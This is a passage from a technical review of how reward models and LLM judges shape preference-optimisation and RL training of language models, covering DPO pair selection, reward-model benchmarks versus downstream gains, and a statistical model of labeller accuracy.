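|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Llama judge | Skywork classifier | 1.4 |
| Rating prompt | one answer, no guidance | two answers with a checklist | 3.1 |
| Scoring | one whole-number rating | average of five ratings | 1.9 |
| Gap between the two ratings | 2 or 3 | 4 or more | 5.4 |
| Rating of the chosen answer | 8 or 9 | 6 or lower | 9.4 |
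| Source of the answers | one from the policy, one from another model | both from the policy | 2.6 |
| The policy's own answer in each pair | sometimes chosen, sometimes rejected | always rejected | 13.5 (three benchmarks) |

All five losing prompts showed the judge two answers at once, in both orders. Some added scoring guidelines or asked for an explanation first. In the most elaborate version, the judge had to answer four to seven yes-or-no questions about the task, written by a smaller model, before rating. The plain prompt also won when He and colleagues switched to the Qwen judge and when they used a different set of prompts for the policy. They suspect that two long answers overload the judge and that checklists limit what it considers. Averaging over both orders also produces half-points, which break ties, so the dropped pairs may have contributed here too. They did not try guidelines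 with a single answer, so it is unclear whether guidelines would hurt there.

The advice on gaps is less well supported. Training on pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 beat training on pairs with a gap of 1 by 1.3 points, and on pairs with larger gaps by 5.4. He et al. reason that pairs with small gaps are noisy and that pairs with large gaps are too easy to teach the policy much. But choosing pairs by gap also changes which prompts are included, since a gap of 4 or more occurs only on prompts where some model failed badly.

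Melikidze and colleagues found that large gaps between the judge's ratings worked well when the prompts were kept fixed. They collected answers from 30 models and varied only the rule for choosing each pair. Pairing the judge's best answer with its worst raised the policy's average score by 11.1 points, compared with 4.6 for random pairs. Two rules that tended to select two strong answers raised it by only 1.6 and 2.3. Most of the benefit from best-against-worst pairs came from AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while the score for following precise instructions fell by 1.6 points. A developer therefore can't rely on a fixed gap of 2 or 3.

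The rating of the chosen answer had a much larger effect. With the distribution of gaps held constant, training on pairs whose chosen answer was rated 8 or 9 gave results 9.4 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen answer was rated 6 or less. Training on a pair rated 9 and 7 therefore helps more than training on a pair rated 3 and 1, although DPO receives the same kind of label for both.

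These differences come from comparing extremes, so improving an ordinary dataset yields smaller gains. He and colleagues started with 14,000 ordinary pairs and improved one thing at a time. The plain prompt added 1.8 points, moderate gaps added 0.5, high ratings added 1.4, and mixing the policy's answers with those of other models added 0.7. Selecting prompts on which different models' answers got similar ratings added the last 1.1. Together these steps raised the average from 40.4 to 45.7.

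### When the policy's own answers always lose

The worst result in AIR came from a dataset with good labels. AIR paired each of the policy's own answers with an answer from another model. When either answer could be the chosen one, the trained policy averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks. When AIR kept only pairs in which a highly rated answer from the other model beat a poorly rated one from the policy, the average fell to 15.9, slightly below the untrained policy's 16.9. When the policy's own answers were always the chosen ones, the average was 23.4.

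He et al. think that the policy learns a shortcut. If one model wrote every rejected answer, its typical phrasing is enough to tell rejected answers from chosen ones, and DPO can lower its loss by making that phrasing less likely, without teaching the policy anything about quality.

A formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, shows how strong this pressure can be. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the share of chosen answers to prompt $x$ that are $y$, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ the share of rejected answers that are $y$, with the two drawn independently. In such data, answer $a$ beats answer $b$ in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and $b$ beats $a$ in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy's implied odds match the ratio of these two products. This gives

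$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so an answer that is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected has its weight multiplied by $2^{10}$, or about a thousand. Training normally stops long before this point, but the formula gives the direction. In AIR's failed run, the rejected answers came from the starting policy, so $\pi_l$ is roughly $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the formula becomes

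$$\pi_{\text{DPO}} \propto \frac{\pi_w^{10}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{9}}$$

The more typical an answer was of the starting policy, the more heavily training pushes it down, however good it is.

Always rejecting the policy's own answers can still improve the policy, though. Pan and colleagues did this with the same starting policy, and its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.7 to 37.6. They drew the rejected answers from the policy as it changed, whereas AIR's had been written in advance. When the policy drops a habit, fresh rejected answers no longer contain it, so training pushes against it less. This may be why their policy did not collapse, but no experiment has isolated the effect of using fresh answers.

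Pan and colleagues also prove that, for small $\beta$, this kind of training is nearly the same as imitating the chosen answers with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In their experiments, plain imitation of the same chosen answers reached 35.8, which supports this result.

### Which answer in the pair matters more

If DPO with fresh rejected answers amounts to imitating the chosen ones, a labeller's most important decision may be which answer it ranks first. Pan and colleagues tested this on ordinary fixed pairs. They used the same Skywork classifier as AIR to sort five answers per prompt into tiers from best to worst. Then they kept one answer in the pair at the same tier, varied the tier of the other, and trained three policies for each combination.

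On prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the AlpacaEval 2 scores were as follows:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *None (starting policy)* | – | 12.7 |
| low | worst | 25.8 |
| medium | worst | 26.7 |
| high | worst | 30.9 |
| best | worst | 36.5 |
| best | low | 34.5 |
| best | medium | 34.2 |
| best | high | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answer moved the score by at most 2.9. In a further test, Pan and colleagues raised the quality of both answers while keeping the gap between the classifier's scores for the two answers about constant, which added 7 to 9 points. Widening the gap while leaving the chosen answers unchanged added only about 1 point. Other benchmarks moved less. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranged from 78.6 to 80.8 across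 all these combinations.

"Quality" in this experiment means the classifier's score, so the steady rise is also evidence for the classifier. AIR found it to be the weaker labeller, but it could still pick out answers worth learning from when given five from models of very different strength. Its errors further down the ranking would have done little harm.

### Filtering existing pairs

Developers also use reward models to clean up preference data labelled by people or other models. In an early attempt, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LIONs*, combined public datasets into 264,000 pairs with labels from people and GPT-4. They wanted to filter the pairs by score, but about two thirds came from datasets that recorded only which answer was preferred. They used Starling-RM-34B, which led RewardBench at the time, to fill in the missing scores.

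The classifier agreed with only 67.7% of the existing labels. Some of the disagreements were surely errors in the labels, since human annotators often disagree with each other. Yu and colleagues still concluded that nearly a third of the classifier's judgements might be wrong, and they kept the original scores where they existed.

They then selected 10,000 pairs with each of five filtering methods and trained a 2-billion-parameter policy on each selection. The methods selected for qualities such as high scores, wide gaps, long answers or varied prompts. Every selection did worse than 100,000 random pairs, but that set was ten times as large, so this does not show that filtering is useless. However, only one method, which combined high scores with a minimum gap, did at least as well as 10,000 random pairs on both benchmarks.

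Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used a different classifier, FsfairX, to check five open preference datasets. Its scores matched 70–80% of the labels in four of them and more in the fifth, which consists only of code. They discarded the pairs where the scores and labels didn't match, along with poorly written prompts and low-scoring answers. A Llama policy trained on the remaining 170,000 pairs, from all five datasets, averaged 54.2 on 14 benchmarks. Training on the unfiltered Tulu 3 data, the best of the five datasets, had given an average of 54.0 with over 50% more pairs.

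The filter had changed the mix of tasks, cutting requests for information from 49% of the Tulu 3 data to 29% of the filtered set. Djuhera and colleagues put back 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code and 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning, and the average rose to 56.0. For the last 3,000, they accepted prompts of only average quality. A labeller can be right about each pair and still leave a worse dataset if the pairs it keeps are concentrated in a few subjects.

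### Pairs that need no labeller

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, succeeded without strong answers or a good labeller to find them, although the results so far suggest that a developer needs both. They had two small Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, answer the 271,000 prompts of the Tulu 3 data. They always used the larger model's answer as the chosen one, without using a reward model or judge to rate the pairs.

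Training Tulu-3-8B-SFT on these pairs with DPO raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it on the original Tulu 3 data raised the score to 63.0. That data had answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters and labels from GPT-4o that cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel their own pairs. On about a fifth of them, GPT-4o disagreed with the rule that the larger model wins, but the model trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 62.9, no better than with the rule.

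They hypothesize that DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, so the policy can move further in the direction of that difference than either answer does. They showed this by counting bold section headings. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Using DPO to teach it to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81, and nearly every word became a heading. Training it to prefer two over three instead lowered the average to 1.1.

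Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes. Each model is represented by a direction, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the true one. Let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of this angle for the models that supply the chosen and the rejected labels. Training moves the student along the difference between these two models' directions. The part of this movement along the true direction is proportional to $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the model supplying the chosen labels is the better of the two, even if both are worse than the student. The two models' mistakes also add an error, but in a space with many dimensions it rarely lines up with the student's own error.

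This helps explain why a labeller that is wrong on many pairs can still produce a good policy. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out, as long as the chosen answers are better on average. But a feature that consistently separates chosen from rejected answers can grow far beyond anything in the data, as the headings did.

Gains from training depend on more than the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. Results improved as the average difference in quality, rated by GPT-4o on a scale of 1 to 5, rose to about 0.55, and then levelled off. Chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is much weaker than the policy, gave smaller gains than expected from the difference in quality. Pairing answers from the 72-billion-parameter model with answers from the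 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made the policy worse than it was before training. Geng and colleagues suspect that in these cases training lowered the probability of rejected answers that were better than anything the policy would write.

Once the chosen answers were about as good as the policy's own, better ones added little. This fits AIR's results, where the policy's own answers had an average rating of 6.7 and training on chosen answers rated 6 or lower worked badly. It fits less well with the results of Pan and colleagues, who still gained 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 by moving from high-quality chosen answers to the best ones. The two studies measure quality differently, and a classifier's top pick for each prompt is not the same as an answer from a better model.

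Melikidze and colleagues report that the developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 have since used this method. In their own comparison, pairing a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 0.6-billion-parameter one gave a DPO gain of 13.7 points, the largest of any method, including those that used their judge. The advantage shrank sharply when they replaced DPO with two related algorithms, IPO and SimPO, although Geng and colleagues had found that their own pairs also worked with SimPO. The Qwen3 pairs worked poorly for training a reward model, raising its RewardBench 2 score by 10 points, compared with 28 for random pairs labelled by the judge.

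## Reinforcement learning with higher-ranked reward models

In reinforcement learning experiments so far, very inaccurate reward models damage the policy, but improving a reward model beyond a fairly modest benchmark score adds almost nothing, and some of the highest scorers hardly improve the policy at all. This is surprising because the reward model's scores guide every update, so one would expect its accuracy to matter more than it does for DPO.

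### More data and more parameters

In June 2024, Ivison, Wang and colleagues tested in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* whether improving a reward model in the two usual ways, with more training data and more parameters, also improved the policy trained with it. They worked with Tulu 2, an older family of chat models from Ai2. They trained two reward models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback alone, which has about 61,000 pairs with preferences from GPT-4. They trained two more of the same sizes on a mixture of UltraFeedback and five other datasets, about 260,000 pairs in all. They then used each of the four in PPO training of the same 13-billion-parameter policy on the same UltraFeedback prompts.

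| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | PPO average | GSM8K, best-of-16 | GSM8K, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *None (starting policy)* | – | about 51 | 56.8 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 60.5 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 67.0 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 67.5 | 51.5 |

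The PPO average covers 11 benchmarks. The best-of-16 average covers only the eight that call for longer written answers, so the two columns are not on the same scale.

For the 13-billion-parameter reward model, switching to the mixture raised the RewardBench score by almost 19 points and the best-of-16 average by 1.4, but the PPO average fell by 0.6. That fall is too small to count as harm. Elsewhere in the paper, Ivison and colleagues report 61.7 instead of 62.2 for a run with the first reward model and the same settings, so a difference of half a point could easily be chance. Still, a 19-point gain on the benchmark should have produced a visible improvement, and the reward model that ranked highest gave the lowest PPO average of the four.

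Part of the reason may be that the 19-point gain came partly from better judgement about refusals, where Tulu 2 had little room to improve. The mixture raised the smaller reward model's Safety score from 52.2 to 85.9 and its Chat score from 74.3 to 97.2, but Tulu 2 already scored 91.8 on the safety benchmarks before PPO.

In the GSM8K columns, the 70-billion-parameter mixture model was the best of the four reward models at picking out correct answers to school mathematics problems. But when it served as the reward for PPO, the policy's score rose only to 51.5, which is 6.5 points lower than with the other large reward model.

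A better reward model did help when the training prompts required one. With GSM8K's own training questions as prompts, both large reward models produced big gains on GSM8K, and the best policy reached 62%. The small UltraFeedback model did worse on any prompts other than UltraFeedback's. But even a large reward model could fail on unfamiliar prompts. In a later run with a policy built on Llama 3, Ivison and colleagues replaced some of the UltraFeedback prompts with mathematics and coding questions. The average score dropped from 65.8 to 58.9, below the policy's starting average of 61.3.

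### Seventeen reward models and one policy

Malik and colleagues ran a larger test for RewardBench 2. They trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT using PPO with each of 17 of their own reward models. AIR and several other DPO experiments start from the same policy. The prompts came from the Tulu 3 preference data. Each result is an average over nine tasks, taken at the best checkpoint across several training settings. The starting policy averages 54.1, and Ai2's DPO version of it, trained on the Tulu 3 preference pairs, averages 60.3.

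Nine of the reward models were well matched to the task because they were built from the same Tulu models as the policy and trained on the kind of prompts that PPO used. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged widely, from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, about the same as the DPO version. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on RewardBench 2, the second lowest of the nine.

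Below that range, low benchmark scores did predict poor results. A reward model that scored 42.0 produced a policy at 56.4, and one that scored 21.9 produced a policy at 54.2, no better than before training. A third, which scored 6.1, lowered the policy to 38.0. Its score was far below chance, so it consistently preferred wrong answers. Malik and colleagues had flipped training labels to get such bad models for comparison.

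Reporting the best checkpoint probably makes the good reward models look more alike than they are. If a reward model makes the policy worse late in training, the reported result is still the earlier peak. A developer who cannot test every checkpoint might see larger differences between the reward models.

### Different base models and different prompts

The other five reward models were mismatched in their starting model, their training prompts, or both. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu-3-8B-SFT but different fine-tuning. The other two started from Tulu but were trained only on Skywork's preference data, which did not include prompts like those used in PPO.

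The table compares seven reward models that Malik and colleagues trained with the same learning rate for one pass over the data. Some combinations appear twice because the paper lists two reward models for them.

| Reward model started from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Tulu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
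| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

With the Tulu data held fixed, starting from Llama instead of Tulu raised the benchmark score by about 10 points but lowered the PPO result by 3 to 4. With both datasets, the same change lowered the PPO result by 5 to 6 points. The reward model in the last row had the highest benchmark score of all 17 and was the best at picking among 16 answers, but it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the gap remained.

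The prompts had a smaller effect. Replacing the Tulu data with Skywork's lowered scores by 1 to 2 points, but adding Skywork's data to Tulu's did not lower them, so the Skywork pairs were not harmful in themselves. The weaker reward models lacked training on prompts like those used in PPO. Of the mismatched reward models, only the three that started from Llama were strong at best-of-N, although Malik and colleagues describe the whole group that way. The two trained on Skywork data alone score 50.0 and 49.2 on best-of-N, lower than eight of the nine matched models.

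These mismatches can reverse a ranking. Among the 14 reward models that scored 49.8 or more, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of about 0.7 with best-of-16 results and about −0.7 with PPO results. The negative correlation arises because mismatched reward models fill the top places, not because accuracy itself is harmful. Among the nine matched models, the correlation is weak enough to be due to chance. Choosing by the original RewardBench would not have helped, because all five mismatched models (87 to 89) scored higher on it than all nine matched ones (76 to 86).

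Malik and colleagues recommend using a top-ranked reward model's recipe to train a new reward model from one's own policy, instead of downloading the finished model. The advice is based on three Llama-based reward models and a single policy, so it is unclear how widely the penalty for starting from a different model applies.

A benchmark can predict the results of reinforcement learning when its content matches the goal of the training. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also used 17 reward models and the same starting policy, but trained with GRPO on multilingual prompts. Scores on the paper's own test of cultural knowledge explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results, while scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10%.

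### Why selection is easier to predict than training

Best-of-N limits the damage a reward model can do. The user can receive an answer only if the policy writes it among its N samples, and the chance of that is at most N times the answer's original probability:

$$P_{\text{best-of-}N}(y \mid x) \le N\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the policy produces one kind of bad answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model gives it the highest possible score. With N = 16, users will see that kind of answer at most once in 625 prompts.

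Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling. The exact solution to the RLHF problem, from which DPO's derivation starts, gives the odds between any two answers $a$ and $b$ after complete training:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,a)-r(x,b))/\beta}$$

Malik and colleagues mostly used $\beta = 0.05$. At that setting, scoring one point higher multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. No real run gets that far, but every update pushes in that direction, so an answer that was too rare to affect best-of-16 can become the policy's usual reply. A benchmark with a few thousand ordinary answers is unlikely to include such an answer.

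The reward model's accuracy also changes as the policy does. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this in a toy problem where an "answer" is a point on a plane and the true reward is a bumpy surface above it. A small neural network, trained on points from the starting policy, accurately ranked points from that policy. As the policy moved across the plane, the network's accuracy quickly fell, and the true reward rose at first and then declined. Retraining the network on the region the policy had reached fixed the problem, and after three rounds the policy was close to the best possible one. In best-of-N the policy never moves, so the reward model scores the same kind of answers throughout.

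Experiments with language models show the same divergence. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tested several small reward models, each trained in a different way, on a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy, with a larger reward model supplying the gold reward. Three of the small models did about equally well in best-of-N, but two of those three soon made the policy worse under PPO.

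*R-Align* found an even larger difference between two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. They scored 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2 and were within a point of each other on two further benchmarks. Each then provided the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general tasks, but with RRM-32B its average score collapsed. *R-Align* attributes this to RRM-32B often choosing the right answer for a bad reason, such as the answer's use of bullet points. Qwen3-14B also comes from the same model family as the policy, which may have contributed to the difference.

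### The accuracy paradox

If reward models above a certain accuracy all do about equally well, choosing the most accurate one brings little benefit but does little harm. However, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones.

Chen and colleagues trained T5, a family of language models from 2019, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They used three sizes, from 60 million to 770 million parameters, and 3,853 training questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. Chen and colleagues trained these for anywhere from a few steps to several thousand, so that their accuracy varied, and then used them to train T5 with PPO. They scored the resulting policies with three other reward models, which they call highly accurate. For all three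 qualities and all three sizes of T5, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

The grading is the weakest part of this experiment. The table shows how accurate the graders were compared with the reward models under test.

| Quality | Accuracy of the reward models used for training | Accuracy of the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
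| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The graders were barely better than the best reward models they were supposed to check, and got between a fifth and a third of their test items wrong. Differences between policies could therefore reflect the graders' mistakes as much as the quality of the answers.

Looking for the single best policy also favours reward models of intermediate accuracy. Chen and colleagues compared policies across many reward models and many points in PPO training, and reported which combination gave the best policy. When results are noisy, the best policy will often come from an intermediate reward model simply because there are many of them and only one most accurate model.

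They suggest that highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting. But they measured accuracy on test sets, where a reward model that had only memorised its training data would do badly. An accurate model could still have learned patterns that hold in the test set but fail on the policy's new answers, as in the toy experiment. They also observed that the most successful reward models often gave more varied scores, which points to a cause other than accuracy.

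The finding offers little guidance for choosing between leading reward models today, because the most accurate one in the experiment was right 77% of the time on a narrow task. Chen and colleagues call for tests on larger models and other kinds of data. The weaker claim that the most accurate reward model is not always the most effective has held up better. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found this with newer language models of up to 3 billion parameters, even when it measured accuracy on the policy's own answers. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy. Low accuracy was still harmful in those experiments. The reward model with the most widely spread scores produced the largest rise in its own reward, but the gold reward did not rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate.

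### A reward model three times as large

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of reward model size by training models with 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data. They used each to train a 9-billion-parameter policy from GLM, a Chinese family of open models. They measured the policy's average score on five tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge, which was 50.7 before this training.

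| Algorithm and answers per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 4 answers | 52.3 | 53.5 | 1.2 |
| GRPO, 4 answers | 52.0 | 53.6 | 1.6 |
| PPO, 16 answers | 53.0 | 53.6 | 0.6 |
| GRPO, 16 answers | 53.1 | 53.9 | 0.8 |

The larger reward model gave better results in every comparison, making this one of the clearer cases in which a better reward model helped. However, the benefit was small, and it halved when the policy generated 16 answers per prompt instead of 4. Sampling more answers with the small reward model gave much of the same improvement as using the large one. The gains from PPO were also much smaller than those from best-of-N with the same reward models.

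On AlignBench, a test of open-ended questions in Chinese, the smaller reward model had a clear advantage. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one fitted the noise in human preferences more closely. Extra capacity helps a reward model in mathematics, where there are correct answers to learn from, but it may also lead the model to learn annotators' inconsistencies when they disagree.

Larger policies gained less from the same reward model. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 points for a 200-billion-parameter policy. A small published experiment may therefore overstate how much a reward model would help a much stronger policy.

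### A top-ranked reward model in a 2026 recipe

Developers still use highly ranked public reward models for reinforcement learning. In September 2026, Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon published *Rufus-Air*, a complete recipe for turning GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, into a finished assistant. Seven of its eight stages teach skills such as mathematics, coding and web search, mostly with rewards that are hard to cheat. The last stage improves the general quality of the answers using GRPO, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B as the reward model. This reward model ranks sixth, with a score of 78.4, in Malik and colleagues' list of leading models on RewardBench 2, and its Llama-based counterpart ranks first.

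Chang and colleagues put the stage last because they considered its reward the easiest to exploit and wanted to limit the policy's exposure to it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) instead puts this kind of training before all other reinforcement learning, because the training makes answers less wordy and repetitive, which leaves more room for reasoning within a length limit.

The stage produced large gains on Arena-Hard v2, in which Claude Sonnet 4 compares a model's answers with those of an early GPT-4. The win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The policy improved even though it came from the GLM family and the reward model from the Qwen family. This does not directly contradict Malik and colleagues, because they measured mostly skills with checkable answers, while Arena-Hard relies on another language model's judgements. Even after the gain,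 the creative writing win rate remained below the 60.3% of GLM-4.5-Air, the finished assistant that the base model's developers released.

The measured losses were small. Instruction following on IFBench rose from 80.0 to 80.7. The score on one mathematics competition fell by 1.25 points, and the score on another did not change. On Seal-0, a set of search questions with conflicting evidence online, the score fell from 54.0 before the stage to 51.4 in the final model. Chang and colleagues do not attribute that drop to any one stage, but this was the only stage between the two measurements.

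The experiment did not include a lower-ranked reward model for comparison, so the gains cannot be credited to the reward model's rank. The training also needed several precautions. A length penalty lowered the positive scores of overlong answers, and the released model is the policy after 29 steps of training. Most importantly, the stage worked only with suitable prompts. Training on the varied, complex prompts from HelpSteer3 raised the reward only slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts about precise instructions or tool use were also unsuitable, because the reward model could not reliably tell whether an answer met all the requirements.

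The reward model's scores on existing answers did not predict this. Before training, Chang and colleagues used the reward model to score the chosen and rejected answers in three human preference datasets. The average gap between chosen and rejected answers was widest on HelpSteer3, at 6.7 points, and narrowest on HH-RLHF, an older set of short conversations, at 4.2. The final run used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, after a first attempt with the unfiltered set noticeably worsened coding and instruction following.

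## Why accuracy on benchmark pairs can differ from accuracy on a policy's own answers

When a reward model labels training data, it often compares answers that one policy wrote to the same prompt. These answers tend to be more alike than the two in a benchmark pair, which may come from a strong model and a weak one. A reward model can therefore do well on the benchmark but little better than guessing on the policy's answers. The benchmark's top-ranked reward model can also be less accurate than others on those answers.

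### A worked model

Suppose the true quality of the answers to a prompt follows a bell curve with standard deviation $t$. A labeller's score is the true quality plus an independent random error, also bell-shaped, with standard deviation $s$. The correlation between score and quality is then

$$r = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + s^2}}$$

The labeller orders two random answers correctly when the difference between their scores has the same sign as the difference between their qualities. These two differences also have correlation $r$, and a standard result for normal variables gives the chance that their signs agree:

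$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan(t/s)}{\pi}$$

Only the ratio $t/s$ matters, so halving the spread in quality costs as much accuracy as doubling the noise.

The same model gives the benefit of best-of-N. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so the highest-scoring of 16 answers is on average $1.77\,r\,t$ better than a typical answer. The table applies these formulas to two labellers, using values of $t$ and $s$ invented for illustration.

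| | Labeller A | Labeller B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on benchmark pairs | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy on benchmark pairs ($t = 2$) | 92% | 85% |
| Noise on the policy's answers | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers ($t = 0.3$) | 67% | 75% |
| Gain in true quality from best-of-16 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Gain in the labeller's own score from best-of-16 | 1.03 | 0.75 |

A perfect labeller would gain 0.53. Labeller A leads the benchmark by 7 points but gets only half of the possible gain, while B gets 70% of it. A's own score still rises more than B's, so a developer who watched only the scores would think A had worked better. Wen and colleagues, who use the same model to study overoptimisation, derive that a fraction $r^2$ of a rise in score reflects a real rise in quality. On the policy's answers, this fraction is 26% for A and 50% for B.

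The narrower spread in quality lowers accuracy but can't reverse the ranking by itself. If B's noise had stayed at 1.0, B would have scored 59% on the policy's answers, still behind A's 67%. The ranking reverses only because B's noise is lower on those answers than on the benchmark.

This might happen because B's developers trained it on answers much like the policy's. Or B may overvalue bullet points, which causes mistakes when only one answer has them. If every answer from the policy has bullet points, this bias adds about the same amount to each score and cancels out.

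A labeller with 67% accuracy on random pairs can get fewer than a third of its training labels wrong if each training pair consists of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers, because those usually differ more in quality than two random answers. With 16 answers per prompt, the model implies that A would label about 92% of these pairs correctly and B about 99%. Pairs chosen by random rank, as in the Berkeley experiment, would contain more errors.

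The model also overstates the benefit of heavy optimisation. Its errors are independent of everything else, so choosing among more answers always raises true quality, though by less and less. Real reward models have systematic errors that a policy can exploit. Wen and colleagues found pairs of reward models with similar accuracy in which one kept improving the selected answers while the other eventually made them worse.

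### Small gaps in practice

Accuracy depends strongly on how much two answers differ in quality. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 choose between two answers to the same Chatbot Arena prompt and compared its choices with reference scores. GPT-5 was right on 66% of the pairs with small quality gaps and 94% of those with large ones. The same judge could therefore score anywhere between these figures on a benchmark, depending on which pairs the benchmark contained.

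Landesberg also had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts separately, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. About four fifths of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts, and tracking that variation raises a judge's overall correlation without helping it choose between answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved, partly because GPT-5 often gave tied scores.

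PPE's correctness test comes closer to the labelling task than RewardBench does. Frick and colleagues took questions with checkable solutions from five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. They had a language model answer each question 32 times and checked every answer. They generally dropped questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, then drew five pairs per question, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, and nobody planted the mistakes.

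The table compares the results with the RewardBench scores from September 2024, for the labellers that have one. All figures are percentages.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE correctness, average | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 56 | 63 | 59 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 61 | 70 | 52 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.2 | 61 | 65 | 49 |
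| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.8 | 61 | 71 | 54 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.3 | 63 | 70 | 58 |
| Athene-RM-70B | – | 69 | 79 | 68 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | – | 64 | 68 | 74 |
| Athene-RM-8B | – | 62 | 71 | 62 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | – | 60 | 73 | 44 |

The leader on RewardBench came last of the nine. In the worked model, an accuracy of 94% means that the spread in quality is about five times the noise, and an accuracy of 56% means that it is about one fifth of the noise. This conversion is rough, because an answer to a checkable question is either right or wrong. The attention bug may have lowered this reward model's score, but the other four from the leaderboard's top seven also fell to between 61% and 63%, and Nemotron did no better than chance on code.

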